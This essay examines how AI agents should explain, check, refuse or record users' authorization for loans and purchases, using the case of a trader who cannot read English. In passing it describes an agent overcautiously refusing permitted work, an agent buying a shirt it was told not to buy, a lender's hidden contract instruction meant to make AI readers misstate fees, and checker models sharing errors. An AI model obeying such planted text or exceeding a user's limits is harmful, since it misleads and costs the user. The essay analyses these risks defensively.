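A customer who cannot follow the menus for a mobile payment may give the shopkeeper her phone and PIN. He then explains the payment, approves it and carries it out, and the record looks as if she had approved it herself. A helper should therefore never hold the PIN or anything else that can authorize a transaction. If the trader's agent accepts a spoken code, the trader should say it herself after the helper has finished explaining.

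### A second AI as the checker

A second AI model could read the trader's contract in seconds, at any hour, for a few cents. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* (Pasquale and Carter, 2025) cites CLAUDETTE, a 2019 program that detected 80% of the potentially unfair clauses in online terms of service. Current models can also explain how a clause would disadvantage a particular user.

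Researchers have tested whether a second AI helps people judge a question they know little about. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

The best-known early experiment appears in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about a story they had not read. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

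In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues ran a harder test, using disputed claims about COVID-19. Overall, people judged the claims about 10% more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single model. The gain was 15.2% for people who started with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. Even with AI advice, people were right only about 70% of the time.

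Debate would probably help the trader less than these results suggest. In the story experiment, judges could see which quotations came from the text, so they had reliable evidence for checking the debaters' claims. Quotations from an English contract would not help her, and a Hausa translation would come from one of the debaters, so she would have to choose between two fluent speakers over a poor phone line.

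The second model would help her more by flagging disagreements with the agent. Each model reads the contract separately and works out what she would owe on days 30, 60, 90 and 120 if she paid nothing. The second model should not see the agent's summary. If the answers differ, a person looks at the contract before the agent signs. Such checks can work. Anthropic's reviewing model, for example, caught most of the dangerous commands that the company's human testers had let through.

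### When the checker makes the same mistakes

An agent and the model checking it may agree and both be wrong. Suppose each misreads the renewal clause in 10 out of 100 contracts. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread it in only 1 contract. If the checker repeats 6 of the agent's 10 mistakes, both will misread it in 6 contracts, and no disagreement will alert the user. A copy of the same model with the same instructions could repeat nearly all 10.

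Real models do make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, from 2025, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also from 2025, Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

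Choosing a checker from another company therefore helps less than one might hope. Both models also read the same document. A dishonest lender could hide an instruction in the contract page telling any AI reader to say the loan has a single fee, and two unrelated models might both follow it.

The checker's maker may also have the wrong incentives. If the developer of the trader's agent earns 8 dollars when she signs, it could lose that money whenever its own checker objects. Pasquale and Carter predict that large companies will build and promote consumer agents that are lenient about the companies' own terms, and that app stores may rank stricter agents lower. They discuss only privacy terms and offer scenarios rather than data, but the credence goods experiments give some reason to take the prediction seriously, because a user who cannot judge the contract also cannot judge the checker.

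### What makes a good checker

A checker needs competence, independence from whoever gains from the signature, access to the actual terms, a duty to the user, and the power to stop the action. The established institutions all fall short on at least one of these.

| | Trial witness | German notary | English solicitor | Second AI from the same developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Yes, though some guidance admits relatives | Yes | May also act for the husband | No |
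| Competence | Can read the form | Trained in law | Trained in law, and must understand the finances | Good, but may share the agent's mistakes |
| Access to the terms | Reads the form | Reads out the full record | Gets them from the bank | Only if it reads the contract itself |
| Duty to the user | To attest honestly | To both parties equally | To the wife alone | Whatever the developer accepts |
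| Power to stop | Can decline to sign | Can refuse to act | Can withhold confirmation | Only if the developer builds it in |

Someone who gains from a refusal isn't independent either. A clerk at the savings cooperative may read both English and Hausa, but the cooperative would like to make the trader's loan itself. The clerk can still help if she knows this, preferably by explaining the clause without recommending a lender.

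Competence means knowing both the language and the subject. A schoolteacher who translates "may renew" correctly might not realize that the lender alone decides.

A checker who can stop an action should rarely be able to overrule the user. UINL, the international notaries' union, expects notaries to refuse a transaction with an illegal purpose. If a loan is lawful but expensive, the checker should be able to delay the signature until the trader has heard the objection, and then leave the choice to her.

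### What a check costs

Whether a checker is worth paying for depends on how much risk remains after the agent explains the action. After the Hausa explanation, the trader's expected loss on the loan was 4.80 dollars. A checker that catches half of the remaining problems would save her 2.40 dollars on average.

The table compares three checkers for four actions, using invented figures. A second AI costs 10 cents, takes seconds and catches 50% of the remaining problems. A bilingual adviser costs 3 dollars, takes an hour and catches 80%. A lawyer costs 100 dollars, takes several days and catches 95%. Each entry is the average saving minus the fee.

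| Action | Expected loss before the check | Second AI | Adviser | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 20 dollars of stock | 0.40 dollars | +0.10 | −2.68 | −99.62 |
| Borrow 200 dollars | 4.80 dollars | +2.30 | +0.84 | −95.44 |
| Pledge a stall worth 3,000 dollars | 240 dollars | +119.90 | +189 | +128 |
| Guarantee a debt with a home worth 20,000 dollars | 1,600 dollars | +799.90 | +1,277 | +1,420 |

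The AI is the best value for the loan, the adviser for the stall and the lawyer for the home. The exact thresholds depend on the invented catch rates, and the AI's catch rate would be much lower if it made the same mistakes as the agent. The table also counts every dollar equally, but losing her stall could end the trader's business, so she has a reason to pay for more checking than the averages suggest.

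How long the check takes also matters. Taking two weeks to review the text is reasonable before buying a flat, but the trader's offer closes tomorrow evening and she needs stock for market day. An adviser she can reach by phone within the hour would be in time, unlike a lawyer she can't see until next week.

She can also combine the cheaper checks. A model from another company reads every loan contract, and the adviser joins the call only when the two models' readings differ. If they differ on 1 loan in 10, the adviser adds an average cost of 30 cents per loan. The adviser should read the disputed clause in the contract before hearing either model's interpretation.

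## When the agent should refuse, wait or do less

Suppose the two models disagree about the renewal clause and the adviser doesn't answer her phone. The agent can no longer reliably tell the trader what she would be agreeing to, but it has options besides signing or refusing.

| Response | What it could mean for the trader's loan |
|---|---|
| Narrow the action | Borrow 100 dollars instead of 200 |
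| Choose a version she can reverse | Use a lender that takes the money back within a week at no charge |
| Wait | Leave the offer unsigned until tomorrow afternoon |
| Hand over to a person | Try the adviser again, or call the trader's sister, who reads English |
| Warn and proceed | Advise her against the loan, but sign if she still asks for it |
| Refuse | Sign nothing and tell her why |

Refusing protects her from the contract but may leave her with nothing to sell on market day. Courts and regulators have long had to decide when a stronger party may go ahead with a deal that the other party does not understand, and their tests are a good place to start.

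### What the bank knew about the Amadios

In 1977 an Australian bank manager, Mr Virgo, brought a mortgage document to the kitchen of Mr and Mrs Amadio, Italian immigrants aged 76 and 71 with a limited grasp of written English. The document guaranteed all present and future debts of their son Vincenzo's building company, with no time limit, but Vincenzo had told them it covered about $50,000 for six months. When Mr Amadio mentioned the six months, Virgo corrected him, but he didn't bring up the amount because the couple hadn't. They signed without reading the document, the company collapsed, and the bank demanded about $240,000.

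In 1983 the High Court of Australia upheld an order setting the guarantee aside. Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* reproduces much of the reasoning. Justice Deane asked whether the couple had a "special disability" that left them nowhere near equal to the bank, and whether this was evident enough to make it unfair for the bank to accept their signatures. Such a disability can be illiteracy, poverty, illness or the lack of a necessary explanation. If both are true, the stronger party must prove that the deal was fair, just and reasonable. Justice Mason added that the stronger party need only know facts that would make any reasonable person suspect the disadvantage.

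Virgo knew that the couple were old, had poor English and relied on Vincenzo, who badly needed their signatures. Virgo also knew that the company could not pay its debts. The bank had helped it look prosperous by choosing which of its cheques to honour. Mr Amadio's remark about six months showed that he had misunderstood a basic term. Deane held that the bank then had to make "a simple inquiry" about whether anyone had explained the document properly.

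A wrong answer in teach-back gives an agent the same kind of warning. Virgo corrected the one mistake he heard but not the more expensive one, so an agent that hears one wrong answer should ask about the other important terms too. A developer could not safely leave out the questions to avoid hearing wrong answers, because the court treated wilful ignorance like knowledge.

The doctrine may still give the trader little protection, because it depends on what the lender knew. A lender that deals only with her software might have no reason to suspect that she can't read the contract, and the agent may be the only party with that information.

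Deane also considered leaving the couple liable for the $50,000 they had meant to risk. He decided against it because proper advice would have led them to ask about the company's account, and they would then have signed nothing. The same reasoning limits when an agent should narrow an action. If a user misunderstood a $200 loan, the agent should not assume she wants a $100 one. It has to ask whether she would want the smaller loan if she knew everything important about it.

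### When a warning is enough

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, sets two standards that depend on what a firm does for its client. It does not cover the trader's loan, but it distinguishes carrying out an order from giving advice. The table combines Article 25 of the law, in *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms*, with the more detailed rules in *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, as now in force in the UK.

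| | Appropriateness | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The client chooses and the firm carries out the order | The firm advises the client or manages her investments |
| What the firm must find out | Her knowledge and experience | Her knowledge, experience, finances, goals and ability to bear losses |
| If the product does not fit | It must warn her, but may proceed | It must not recommend the product or decide to buy it for her |
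| If she does not give the information | It must warn her, but may proceed | It must not recommend anything |

A firm can skip the appropriateness test for simple products, such as ordinary listed shares, if the client approached the firm and the firm tells her it is not doing the test.

Suitability is the better model for the trader's agent. She asked it to find a loan, and it picked the lender, so she is relying on its judgement. *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*, from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, applies the same standard to automated investment advice. Under the detailed rules, using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility. A developer should not be able to escape the stricter standard by having the agent list three loans and ask the user to choose, because an agent that picked those three from twenty has already given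 advice.

Warnings also work worst for the users who most need them. The trader would not learn what could go wrong from reading "This product may not be appropriate for you." But if she had already chosen a lender herself and could explain the terms, the agent could reasonably state its objection and then do as she asked.

Under the suitability rules, when one person represents another, the firm assesses the client's finances and goals but the representative's knowledge and experience. By analogy, the trader's sister could be the one who understands the contract, but the trader's own income would still determine whether the loan was affordable. The rule covers only human representatives, so an agent could not use its own expertise to pass the test.

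The EU had planned to make it harder for clients to proceed after failing an appropriateness test. They would have had to make an express request after the warning, according to *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Linklaters. The package consisted of a directive containing this rule and a regulation on product information, according to the European Commission's *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026). On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament passed one of the two laws and rejected the other by 15 votes, according to *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), a statement by Renew Europe, one of its political groups. The regulation passed, so the express-request rule seems to have been rejected with the directive. It is still a sensible rule for an agent, because a user who stays silent after a warning has not asked to proceed.

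### Waiting before she signs

Many laws let buyers cancel certain contracts within a few days of signing, but few buyers seem to do so. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, that had to give customers three days to cancel. Of the 155 that said they gave the required notice, 35% reported that customers never cancelled and another 29% that fewer than 1% did. Only about one in nine of the businesses he called agreed to answer, and those that did relied on memory. But in Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern still saw little evidence that people cancel often.

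The right to cancel may still be useful even if few buyers use it, since most may be content with what they bought. Sovern describes a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers in which nobody had used the federal right to cancel a door-to-door sale, and 78% of the buyers were very satisfied. However, 82% said that their goods had arrived after the three-day cancellation period, so they would have had to cancel before seeing what they had bought. The trader would have the same problem, because the first renewal fee arrives on day 30, almost four weeks after a three-day period would have ended.

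Telling people aloud about their right to cancel seems to help. Among sellers who gave only the written notice, 53% said that customers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. The sellers chose whether to mention it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that agents that talk to users might help by mentioning it too.

A pause before signing should protect the trader better than a right to cancel afterwards, because she owes nothing if she forgets to confirm the loan. Australian research from Deakin University, reported in Consumer Action's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, found that around 30% of consumers responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* notes that buyers rarely cancel in industries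 where a long time passes before they sign. These buyers may have already thought the decision through.

The trader has until tomorrow evening to accept the loan, so the agent could arrange to call her at noon, repeat the figures and ask for her decision then. Waiting could harm her if she needed the money today and went to a worse lender instead. For a payment as small as a bus fare, such a delay would be unreasonable.

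### The case against refusing

Even the British committee that proposed a cooling-off law in 1962 thought that limiting adults' freedom to make a bargain on the spot was "novel and not inherently attractive", according to Sovern. Justice Dawson made a similar objection in his Amadio dissent, writing that the couple's age was not an infirmity and that having another first language did not mean they couldn't understand. Mr Amadio had been active in many land deals and could have asked the bank how much the company owed.

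Refusal can also leave people worse off than a bad contract would. A 1968 study of door-to-door selling, which Sovern quotes, found that many low-income customers knew they were paying too much. They could not get credit elsewhere, so they had to pay the price or go without. An agent that refuses expensive credit decides for them that they will go without. Language models also refuse requests from less educated users more often, so refusals would do the most harm to the people who most need an agent.

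In an invented example, 100 traders want the same 200-dollar loan, and each would earn 60 dollars from the extra stock before fees. Seventy repay on day 30, and each gains 40 dollars after fees. The other 30 repay on day 120, after 80 dollars in fees, and each loses 20. Refusing all 100 would save the slow payers 600 dollars in total but cost the others 2,800. If the contract also put the traders' stalls at risk, and just one trader lost a stall worth 3,000 dollars, the group would have been better off without the loans.

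These averages show that refusing can also harm users, but they do not justify signing for someone who has misunderstood. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky and he knows it, others may warn him but must let him cross.

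The trader who thinks her debt can never exceed 220 dollars has not chosen to risk owing 280, so the agent does not overrule any decision she has made about that risk when it declines to sign. If she understands the renewals and wants the loan anyway, a refusal does overrule her, and the agent's opinion that she is paying too much is not a good enough reason to refuse.

### Helping her decide, and lowering the stakes

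A user whom the agent stops, like the man on the bridge, still needs a way to do what they set out to do. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities addresses the same need. It recognizes that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them access to the support they may need to use it. Safeguards must respect the person's will and preferences and prevent conflicts of interest and undue influence. The committee that monitors the convention wants this support to replace systems in which a guardian decides for the person. Australia and Canada have declared that they understand the article to allow someone else to decide for the person in some circumstances.

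Article 12 gives the trader no legal claim, because being unable to read English is not a disability, but its reasoning still applies to her. If she fails a check, she may need a picture, a different translator or her sister on the phone. Her failure does not justify giving the decision to someone else. The requirement about conflicts of interest would exclude a relative who wants a share of the loan.

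If she still can't say what the loan would cost after all this help, the agent has no authorization to sign it. It can then try to change the deal. A loan with one repayment and no renewals could cost her less and would give her less to understand. The agent should try lowering the stakes in this way before refusing, because it makes a valid yes more likely and reduces the money she would lose by agreeing mistakenly.

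### Whom the agent is loyal to

Several legal scholars would give AI agents, or the companies behind them, the duties of a fiduciary, someone the law requires to act in another person's interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) applies the idea to conversational agents and compares them with doctors, whose expertise leaves patients vulnerable. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes two duties that human agents owe. Loyalty means putting the user's interests ahead of the agent's own. Care means being as competent and diligent as agents normally are in that situation, with a higher standard for those with special skills.

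An agent can sometimes be disloyal to its user by refusing. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a developer that imposes its own idea of harmlessness on an agent can deprive the user of a benefit that a loyal human agent would have obtained. The paper proposes training agents to be loyal to the user except when an action would break the law. By this standard, an agent that refused every high-interest loan to spare its developer bad publicity would be disloyal.

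The paper suggests understanding loyalty as maximizing the user's benefit above all else, but an agent that decided for itself what benefited the trader could overrule her whenever it disagreed. Maximizing her benefit could also harm other people, even if the agent acted lawfully. If the lender's app collected her customers' phone numbers, for example, a cheaper loan would benefit her but harm them.

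*Governing AI Agents* (2025) questions how well the duty of loyalty fits software. Loyalty rules exist to stop human agents from exploiting their position, and legal scholars have firmly rejected the idea that AI agents act in their own interest. The paper notes that AI agents can still deceive users or fail to serve them. The developer is the obvious self-interested party, since it may earn 8 dollars when the trader signs. The duty would therefore do more good if it bound the developer, who controls the agent's instructions and can pay damages.

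For refusals, a workable version of the duty would require the agent to pursue the user's own goals, tell her when it thinks an action works against them, and never sign or refuse for the developer's benefit. The agent would still have to decline actions that are illegal or would seriously harm someone else.

### Choosing the response

The following table assumes that the agent knows the terms and sees no sign of fraud. If the agent can't find out what a contract would cost, it should not sign, however well the user answers.

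| What is at stake | She passed the check | She has failed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Small and reversible, such as 15 dollars of goods she can return | Act | Act if she knows she is buying, and offer to handle the return |
| Small and permanent, such as a 5-dollar bus ticket with no refund | Act | Warn her, and proceed only if she asks again |
| Large and reversible, such as a 300-dollar freezer she can return for 14 days | Act, and remind her before the 14 days end | Reserve it without paying, and bring in a person |
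| Large and permanent, such as a loan | Act on a separate yes, after a pause if the offer allows one | Sign nothing yet, and look for a smaller deal, a cheaper source or a person |

"Large" has to mean large for this user. Losing 60 dollars could ruin the trader's month, while an accountant might not notice it.

For small purchases, a user who passes the check needs no further protection, and more questions would only tire her. If she fails the check on the returnable goods, the likely loss is still tiny because the agent can return them. The agent has to handle the return itself, since she may not manage the seller's return page. It can't undo the purchase of the bus ticket, so it should first tell her in one sentence what she might lose. If she still asks for the ticket, the agent should buy it, because refusing would insult her and save only 5 dollars.

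The freezer is safe to buy once she understands it, but the right to return it won't help her much if she forgets the deadline, so she needs the reminder. If she has failed the check, the agent should not rely on that right, because she might not realize that anything was wrong until the 14 days had passed. Reserving the freezer holds the price while someone helps her.

Once she has signed a loan, neither she nor the agent can easily undo it. So even after she passes the check, the agent should ask her to confirm again, in case her first yes was hasty or misheard, and give her time to think without a salesman or a customer waiting. If she has failed the check twice, her yes does not authorize the contract, and the possible loss is too large for a warning to make up for that. Because she still needs stock, the agent should try the other options before it finally refuses.

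A user may correctly answer every question about a loan that the agent considers a bad deal. The agent should then say that it doesn't recommend the loan, explain why, and sign if she expressly asks it to.

### The trader fails twice

Suppose the phone line is poor, and the trader answers "220" when the agent asks what she would owe on day 70. The agent explains the renewals again in different words and asks about day 45. She says 220 again, but the right answer is 240. The agent would normally allow her a third attempt, but it should first try to make the loan simpler.

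The agent asks the lender to switch off the automatic renewal. If the lender agrees, the agent has to find out what happens if the borrower misses the payment due on day 30, because a single large penalty could be worse than three renewals. If the lender charges only a 15-dollar late fee, the most she could owe falls from 280 dollars to 235, and the agent can explain the new loan in two sentences and check both.

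If the lender won't change the contract, the agent goes back to the savings cooperative, which charges 10 dollars a month. The cooperative may want to see the trader in person on Monday, after market day. She can decide whether saving at least 10 dollars is worth missing a day's trade, since she knows her business better than the agent does. If the cooperative doesn't work out, the agent offers to call someone she trusts, such as her sister, who can read the clause and talk it through with her. The trader still makes the decision.

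Suppose the lender says no, the trader can't wait until Monday and her sister doesn't answer. The agent should now decline to sign, at least for today. "I can't help with that request" would be a bad way to say so, because it gives her nothing to dispute. A better refusal would be:

> I haven't signed, and you owe nothing. This loan gets bigger if you pay late, and I don't think I've explained that well enough. The offer is open until tomorrow evening. I can explain it again, keep trying your sister, or look for a smaller loan. If you think I've misunderstood you, you can tell me what I got wrong. You can also ask for a person to review this, or go to the lender yourself.

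The agent gives a reason she can argue with and blames its own explanation, not her. It states the deadline so she knows how long she has to object. The offer of a review is honest only if the developer employs someone who speaks Hausa and can reply before tomorrow evening. Mentioning the lender makes clear that the agent is declining to act for her and cannot forbid the loan.

She might reply, "I know it grows. I said 220 because I always pay on time." In that case the agent had mistaken her rejection of its question for a misunderstanding. It should use the third attempt to ask what another trader would owe if he paid nothing until day 45. If she says 240 and answers the remaining questions correctly, the agent should accept that it was wrong to refuse and ask her whether she wants to borrow.

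## Recording, limiting and undoing an authorization

Suppose the trader answers the remaining questions correctly and says "borrow". The agent now has permission to sign only the contract it explained to her. If the lender has since raised the fee from 20 dollars to 25, her yes does not cover the new version, and the agent has to ask her again. She can't compare the two texts herself, so the agent's software has to make sure the agent signs the contract she agreed to.

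### Signing what she heard

Under an EU payment law rule called dynamic linking, a customer who pays online must be able to see the amount and the payee, and the code that approves the payment works only for that amount and payee. If a thief changes either one afterwards, the code becomes invalid.

An authorization that specifies only the amount and payee is enough for most purchases but not for a loan. The lender could add three more renewals to the trader's contract without changing its name or the 200 dollars. The agent should save the list of terms it explained and compare it with the contract just before signing. If a term has changed or an important new one has appeared, the agent has to ask her again, but it doesn't need to call her about a corrected spelling mistake.

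The comparison protects her only if the list she heard is accurate. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. They had tampered with the software that displayed the transaction, so several experienced people approved what looked like a routine transfer but actually gave the thieves control of the funds. Requiring more than one signer didn't help because they all relied on the same false display.

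The trader hears the terms from the agent instead of reading them on a screen, so a separate program should work out the main terms from the exact file the agent is about to sign and block the signature if they differ from what she heard.

### How a payment mandate works

Payment companies are building similar links into agents' purchases. The best-documented system is the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and the payment mandate covers how much she pays, to whom and from which account.

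If the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The seller prepares the final order and signs it digitally, which commits it to the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a hash of the order, a short code that would change if anyone altered the order.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app, shows her the mandates. She approves them, for example with her fingerprint, and the surface signs them.
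4. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment mandate and releases a token for this purchase.
5. The seller checks that she approved the same order it signed, and its payment processor checks the payment. Both send back signed receipts.

The trusted surface must run on fixed code, without a language model, because AP2 treats every language model as a possible attacker. The precaution is sensible, but it makes the system harder to use for someone who can't read, because the agent's fluent Hausa explanation could not serve as the trusted surface. A spoken version would probably have to use recorded phrases, with ordinary software inserting the amount and the seller's name.

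AP2 also allows the signature to be made with a key that belongs to the agent's developer, which vouches that the user approved. The developer may also provide the trusted surface. A seller can then verify that the developer reported the user's approval, but has to trust the developer that the user gave it.

A user can also approve a purchase in advance. She signs "open" mandates that set limits, and the agent signs the final mandates when it finds a purchase within them. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which the user allows the agent one hour to buy one pair of limited-edition sneakers in her size, from one shop, for at most 200 dollars. The agent finds a pair for 199 dollars.

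| Limit | Example | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Items and quantity | One pair of gold sneakers | The seller |
| Permitted sellers | One named shop | The seller and the payment companies |
| Price of each purchase | At most 200 dollars | The payment companies |
| Frequency | Monthly, at most 12 times | The payment companies |
| Total budget | 1,000 dollars | The payment companies |
| Expiry | One hour after signing | Everyone who receives the mandate |

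AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task. A seller that isn't sure the order matches what the user wants can also require the user to come back and confirm.

Limits can mislead when they combine. A mandate for up to 12 monthly purchases of up to 200 dollars each allows the agent to spend 2,400 dollars in total. Adding the 1,000-dollar budget would stop the agent after five 200-dollar purchases. A user who heard only "up to 200 dollars" would have misunderstood the mandate, just as the trader could have misunderstood her loan.

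The card networks are taking a similar approach. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to give shoppers, sellers and banks a common record of what the user authorized. According to Legal Context Protocol, the user's bank first signs a credential that links her identity to her card and lasts about a year. She then signs the limits for a particular task. The FIDO Alliance says a biometric check ties her to those instructions and to the resulting purchase. According to the project's own description, if she is present, she confirms the final values herself and the agent only forwards them.

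A simpler limit is to keep the agent away from most of the user's money. The trading app Robinhood gives agents a separate account with a fixed spending limit and a one-tap shutoff, according to the blog XOOMAR. If the account holds 200 dollars and can't be overdrawn, the agent can't spend 300 from it, even if every other check fails. But this wouldn't stop the agent from signing a loan contract, because the debt doesn't have to be paid from that account.

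### When the seller never sees the limit

A user's limits protect her only if they reach someone who enforces them. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, August 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop recorded that the order came through her account, the payment service recorded the charge, and the agent's developer has her instruction. All three records may be correct, but nothing links the charge to the task she set.

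The shop accepted the order because the agent had a valid access token, a digital key the user may have approved weeks earlier. That token let the agent buy things in general. The developer didn't pass on her instruction not to buy this shirt, so the shop couldn't check the order against it.

Luitel proposes that the developer turn each request into a signed rule, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", which the user approves before the agent starts. Every request after that would include a reference number for the task, and the shop would check the rule before accepting an order. Each company would keep a record that nobody could alter without being noticed.

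AP2 already supplies some of this, since its open mandates carry the user's limits to the companies that check them. But a shop that also accepts ordinary logins will never ask for a mandate, and an agent told only to search would have no reason to create one. Shops would have to refuse orders from agents that cannot show permission for that particular purchase to fix this. They would lose some sales, and may have little reason to do it unless they must pay for the mistakes.

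Luitel describes the AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, which would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or develop standards for proving that a user gave an agent authority. However, it would not expressly require a chain of evidence from the user's request through every company involved. NIST's first project on agent identity covers agents inside organizations and leaves consumer agents for later.

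### What a mandate does not prove

A mandate does not prove that the user understood what she approved. AP2 describes the trusted surface as "trusted to get informed user consent", but it does not test whether the user is informed. The trader's fingerprint shows that she was there, and the hash shows which order the approval covers. Every check would succeed even if she approved a mandate in English that she could not read.

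For purchases made in the user's absence, AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks she wants and the user to confirm it. In teach-back, the user would do the explaining. The agent's version can catch a mistake about her request, such as the wrong shoe size, but a user who doesn't understand a term will confirm it as readily as one who does.

A mandate also can't show whether the agent chose well. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and a fare that no longer includes checked bags. It stays within the budget, and every seller delivers what it promised. Wagman suggests adding conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". This condition would have prevented the worst mistake, but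 the user has to think of it in advance or have an agent that suggests it.

AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits, so someone could write one for loans, such as "the total owed must never exceed 220 dollars". The lender's software could then automatically reject the trader's contract. She fully understands that limit, even though she can't read the clause that breaks it. This may be the most valuable use of mandates for users who cannot check what they sign.

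### Who pays under American law

Suppose an American customer connects an agent to her bank account and tells it to spend at most 200 dollars on a freezer, but it pays 260. Regulation E, the main federal rule on transfers from bank accounts, protects her well against thieves. If someone steals her debit card and she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, she loses at most 50 dollars.

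The rule protects her much less when she has shared her access. If she gave someone her card or login, that person's transfers generally do not count as unauthorized unless she had already told the bank that the person could no longer make them. Under the official commentary on the rule, she is fully liable when such a relative or co-worker goes beyond what she allowed.

Whether an AI agent falls under this exception is not settled. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, which excludes the software but includes its developer. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which represents American retail banks, says the usual limits on a customer's losses may not apply when agents are involved. Its members would benefit from that reading, but it is plausible when the customer deliberately connected the agent. The argument is weaker if a criminal took over the agent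 with hidden instructions, because the customer never chose to give the criminal access.

Contract law does not clearly help her either. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to make a binding contract even if no human reviewed it. It also lets a customer who types "10" instead of "1" in an automated shop cancel the order if the shop gave her no chance to correct the error. She must notify the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. But this rule covers a person's own error in dealing with someone else's software. If her own agent orders ten freezers, she probably has to rely on the general law of mistake, which is harder to use.

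The next table applies these rules to a purchase from her bank account. The last column is a judgement about prevention, and the law may not follow it.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss now | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses her stolen card | The bank, apart from a small share if she reports it quickly | The bank |
| The seller agrees to 200 dollars but charges 260 | The seller, once she disputes the charge | The seller |
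| Her agent ignores the 200-dollar limit | She does, unless the developer refunds her | The developer |
| She approves 260 dollars after a misleading explanation from the agent | She does, unless she can prove a claim against the developer | The developer |

Credit cards follow different rules and, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes, give shoppers different grounds for a dispute. A user with little legal knowledge can hardly be expected to predict what mistake her agent will make and choose a card that would let her dispute it.

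### The European and British positions

European law is more favourable to the user by default. *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) explains that under the general rules on representation, an agent's purchase binds the user only if it is within the authority she gave. The main exception is apparent authority, where the seller reasonably believed that the agent was allowed to buy. A shop that sees a valid login and no limit could try to rely on that exception. New EU digital identity wallets could make this harder, because they can carry a limit that the shop can check, such as a statement that the agent may spend up to 100 euros.

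Rida adds that the user may have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, including under product liability law. The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. They compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses. A user whose agent overpaid by 60 euros would instead need a claim under her contract with the developer.

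EU payment law adds two useful protections, and the UK has kept both. If a customer denies authorizing a payment, the bank's record that someone used her card or login is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorized it. And if she agreed to a payment that goes through the seller, such as a card payment, without knowing the exact amount, she can generally ask for a refund within eight weeks if the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. This refund right suits purchases that an agent makes in her absence, though if she had signed a limit of 200 euros, she would find it hard to call a charge of 199 euros unexpected.

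The UK Supreme Court held in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023) that a bank must generally carry out a payment that a customer orders herself, even if a fraudster has tricked her. Under the same judgment, a bank must do more when an agent gives the order and the bank has reason to suspect that the agent is defrauding the customer. A mistake by a software agent would not obviously raise that suspicion.

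### The argument over the bill

Banks have started to settle the question through their own terms. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, Wells Fargo tells customers that from 24 November 2026 it may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes the agreement's warning that using an agent is "AT YOUR OWN RISK". Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that several other large American banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. Strict terms for outside agents could therefore also steer customers towards the banks' own products.

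Terms like these cannot remove customers' federal rights, because the law behind Regulation E forbids such waivers. They matter most where the law is unclear, and a customer who reads them may give up on a claim she could have won. California is examining whether the banks are shifting losses unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

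The banks have a reasonable argument too. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer told the agent to do, so the bank can't easily stop a purchase that breaks her instructions. At the conference that PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

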